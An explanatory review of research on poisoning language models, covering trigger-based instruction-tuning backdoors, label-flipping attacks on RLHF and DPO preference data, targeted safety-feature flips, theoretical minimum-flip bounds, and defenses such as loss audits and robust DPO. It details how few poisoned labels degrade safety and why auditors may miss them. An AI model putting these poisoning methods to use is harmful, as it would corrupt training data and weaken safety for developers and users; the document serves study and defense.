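Dirty-label poisons work well in text. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked the training stage in which a language model learns to follow written instructions for many tasks. They used the name "James Bond" as a trigger, aiming to make the model treat any text that mentioned him as positive or harmless.

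"Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning" trained a model on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets and added poisons to five of them. A dirty-label poison was a negative text that mentioned James Bond but was labeled positive. The paper then tested the model on negative texts about James Bond from 13 other datasets.

The model misclassified 92.8% of these texts when trained with 100 dirty-label poisons, about 2% of the training data, compared with 55.6% for 100 clean-label poisons and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Wan and colleagues consider dirty-label poisons relevant where a developer collects user data automatically and nobody inspects it.

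They also tested a simple audit. They trained a model on the poisoned data, ranked the examples by loss, and deleted those with the highest loss. The result depended heavily on how long the model had trained:

| Model used for the ranking | Data deleted to remove half of the poisons |
|---|---|
| No training on this data | 22.4% |
| Two passes through the data | 6.3% |
| Six passes | 53.2% |

After six passes, the ranking was no better than deleting examples at random, which would remove half of the poisons along with half of the data. By then the model had learned the poisons, much as image models memorize their wrong labels.

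The audit worked fairly well after two passes, deleting roughly 300 examples, about 50 of them poisons. Retraining on the rest reduced the misclassification rate to 35.2%, and validation accuracy fell by 3.0%. The other roughly 250 deletions could have been natural label errors or correctly labeled examples that were hard to classify, so the developer would have weakened the attack without learning that there had been one.

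Stopping training after two passes worked even better against the attack, with 21.4% misclassification, but reduced validation accuracy by 4.5%. The attack mostly fails even though all 100 poisons stay in the data.

### Natural errors as ready-made poisons

To choose their poisons, Wan and colleagues scored each candidate text x by

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive | x))

where count(x) is the number of times the trigger appears, p is a language model's probability that the text is positive, and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. The score is high for texts that repeat the trigger and seem negative to the model. With a positive label, such texts push the model hardest to link the trigger with positivity, because nothing else in them explains the label.

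For the clean-label attack, the researchers searched only texts already labeled positive. The search turned up many mislabeled texts, which they removed by hand. The remaining clean-label poisons were often only marginally positive.

This makes the distinction between dirty and clean labels seem rather slight. Like many label audits, the search looks for positive labels that a model rates as unlikely. It returns both natural errors and borderline texts, and only a person's judgment separated them.

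An attacker could also exploit the natural errors. Wan and colleagues made their candidate texts by automatically replacing names in existing datasets with the trigger. An attacker could do the same to a negative review that an honest annotator had mislabeled "positive", and keep the label. The review would then be a dirty-label poison whose wrong label was a natural error. Tracing the label would lead to the honest annotator, though comparing the text with the original dataset would reveal the changed name. Wan and colleagues discarded these examples, so they did not test this attack.

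### Reversing a preference

Developers also train language models on preference data. Each example has a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

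Both methods usually assume that the chance of preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices more probable.

An attacker can poison preference data by reversing a choice, which is a label-only attack. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes this as arguably the most realistic attack on such data, because a malicious annotator could carry it out just by doing the job badly on purpose.

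### How often people disagree about preferences

Honest annotators often choose different responses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained reward models on the human labels of two popular datasets. HH-RLHF contains 161,000 training pairs of chatbot responses, and TL;DR contains 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Even after training on those labels, the reward models gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected in 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 20% of the TL;DR pairs.

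The researchers reversed all of these labels and trained language models on the result. An AI judge then compared the models' responses with those of a baseline model that had no preference training. Reversing the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The researchers concluded that the reversals had corrected more labels than were spoiled.

Fewer than 25% of the HH-RLHF labels may actually be wrong. Some of the disputed pairs are probably close calls, and reversing labels may have helped by making them more consistent rather than more accurate. Still, about 40,000 of its labels are open to dispute, a much larger share than in most of the image datasets.

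### Random flips do little harm

Reward models tolerate many random label errors. Shen and colleagues reversed randomly chosen labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was largely unaffected until they reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% reversed, most models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, and the lowest figure was 78.9%.

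The arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose annotators prefer response A with probability q, and someone then reverses each label with probability p. The chance that the final label favors A is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = 0.5 + (1 − 2p)(q − 0.5)

If 90% of annotators prefer A and 30% of the labels are reversed, 66% of the final labels still favor A. The majority shrinks but still favors A as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. Accuracy barely changes because it depends only on which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that the models instead became less confident, with predicted probabilities drifting toward 50%.

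A developer whose reward model works well despite noisy labels has little reason to pay for cleaner ones. The natural errors then stay in the data, where they could make an attacker's mislabeled samples harder to spot.

### Targeted flips need far fewer labels

An attacker who chooses the labels carefully can do much more damage. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, attacked reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs, most of which concern safe and unsafe responses. Their method has four steps:

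1. Train a reward model on the original labels.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into simpler features, to find features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. Another language model rates how relevant each one is to safety, and the researchers keep the 32 most relevant.
3. Score every pair by how much more strongly the preferred response shows the safe features, and how much less strongly the unsafe ones.
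4. Reverse the labels of the pairs with the highest scores.

They then trained new reward models and measured how often each one preferred the better response on a standard benchmark. These are the results for the smaller of two models, which has a billion parameters:

| Labels reversed | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
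| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 84.1% | 91.3% |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the safety score by nine points when the flips were targeted, but random flips did not lower it. The larger model's score fell by eight points. Random errors largely cancel out because they push the reward model in many directions, whereas the targeted flips all train it to prefer unsafe responses. The results of Shen and colleagues therefore offer little reassurance about a deliberate attack.

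A developer who checked only general chat scores would see nothing wrong after the targeted attack, but an ordinary safety test would reveal the damage because the attack has no trigger.

### Would a reviewer notice?

Suppose a quarter of the labels in this dataset were open to dispute, as in HH-RLHF. A random sample of 500 would contain about 125 disputable labels and two or three of the 510 poisons. The poisons would raise the overall rate from 25% to 25.5%. By the NIST formula for detecting a higher error rate, an auditor who only counted errors and knew the natural rate exactly would have to check about 47,000 labels to detect that increase.

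The individual flips may be easier to recognize. Shi and colleagues reversed the pairs in which the preferred response was most clearly the safer one. A reviewer would probably reject a label that ranked help with a crime above a refusal, and several such labels from one annotator would look suspicious. The researchers measured the effect on the reward model but did not test whether people could find the flips.

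A defender might also find the poisons by using the attack's own scores. Reversing a label changes the sign of a pair's score, which moves the poisons from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Shi and colleagues used the same ranking to clean data by deleting the lowest-scoring pairs. Deleting 4% raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3% to 94.2%. This should also work against the poisons if the features come from a clean model. A developer who has only the poisoned labels would have to use a poisoned model, which might have learned some of the flipped labels.

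### The fewest flips that would work

Theoretical work gives some idea of which flips matter most. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO with a simplified language model, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt. In this model, reversing a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights. The size of the shift is

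β × ‖ψ(A) − ψ(B)‖

where ψ(A) and ψ(B) are the features of the two responses and β is a training setting.

Reversing the choice between two nearly identical responses achieves almost nothing, because their features are nearly identical too. Honest annotators also tend to disagree on these pairs. The most effective flips must therefore be in pairs of very different responses, where a wrong choice is often easier to see. Two good answers can differ a lot in style, so a large difference in features need not mean a large difference in quality. Even so, an attacker who reversed only close calls would probably need many more flips. FLIP similarly became far weaker when its labels had to look plausible.

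The same property gives a minimum number of flips. Let g be the gradient of the clean training loss at the weights the attacker wants. Training can settle there only if the flips cancel g. Each flip contributes at most 2β, because the features have length at most 1, so the attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. The training loss adds up over all the pairs, so for a fixed target g usually grows with the dataset, and so does the number of flips. This differs from the finding that backdoors in language models need a nearly constant number of poisons. A likely reason is that clean data rarely contains the trigger and so does little to oppose a backdoor, whereas an attacker who wants to change a model's general preferences has to outweigh the clean labels.

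Attackers also have some choice about which labels to flip. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Under that assumption, two sets of flips produce the same reward model if they change the feature totals by the same amounts. Suppose a dataset has one feature and three pairs, and the feature's value is higher in the preferred response by 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the first two labels has the same effect as flipping only the third.

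Kusaka and colleagues give a method for turning any existing attack into one that achieves the same result with fewer label changes. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, which is normal. Their proof assumes the attacker can change labels by fractions, so real attacks only approximate this result.

An attacker could presumably use the same freedom to make the flips less noticeable, by choosing a set that avoids the most obvious pairs even if it requires more flips. That would directly exploit natural disagreement, but Kusaka and colleagues minimized the number of changed labels, not how suspicious they looked.

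### Adding new pairs

Some attackers may be able to add examples of their own. One of the datasets in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), for instance, takes its preferences from votes on online comments. In the paper's attack, a language model writes a reply that resembles the preferred one but also mentions a chosen entity, such as a company, favorably or unfavorably. A reader might see nothing wrong with preferring such a reply, so these poisons depend less on label errors for cover.

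In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker can move a simplified model to a target behavior by adding a number of preference pairs proportional to the size of the existing dataset. This is an upper bound, so a smaller attack might also work, although Yang, Xu and Lai describe it as the number the attacker needs.

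Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO. It has the form

added pairs ≥ D − N

where N is the number of existing pairs and D grows with the squared distance between the starting model and the target. If D were 1,000 and N were 100,000, the bound would be −99,000, which rules out nothing. They acknowledge this problem and argue that attackers often want behavior far from the starting model, which makes D large. For a large dataset and a modest change in behavior, the theory leaves open the possibility that a few added pairs would be enough.

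The attacks constructed in the RLHF proofs also consist of many copies of a single pair, so any check for duplicates would find them, however noisy the other labels were.

### Training that doesn't need to find the poisons

A developer can also try to limit the damage without identifying any wrong labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes deleting or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal would shift the gradient most. The developer must choose K, an upper limit on the number of flips, and the method deletes the K pairs with the largest feature differences.

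The difference between two responses is the same size whichever one the label favors, so natural label errors can't change the ranking or hide a poisoned sample from it. But the method deletes correct labels as readily as wrong ones, and the developer learns nothing about whether an attack took place.

The test used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels reversed. The researchers call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each model's output probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference. When the attacker reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest feature differences, deleting those pairs reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018.

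A targeted attack, in which the attacker chose flips that pushed the model toward a particular behavior, was much harder to counter. Yang and colleagues compared training with and without deletion, in both cases with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Deletion reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118.

In further tests on three datasets, the versions with this penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker had flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defense could do more harm than the attack, because it discarded clean data and the penalty introduced bias. The attack by Shi and colleagues did serious damage with 0.5% of the labels, well below the range in which this defense reliably helped.
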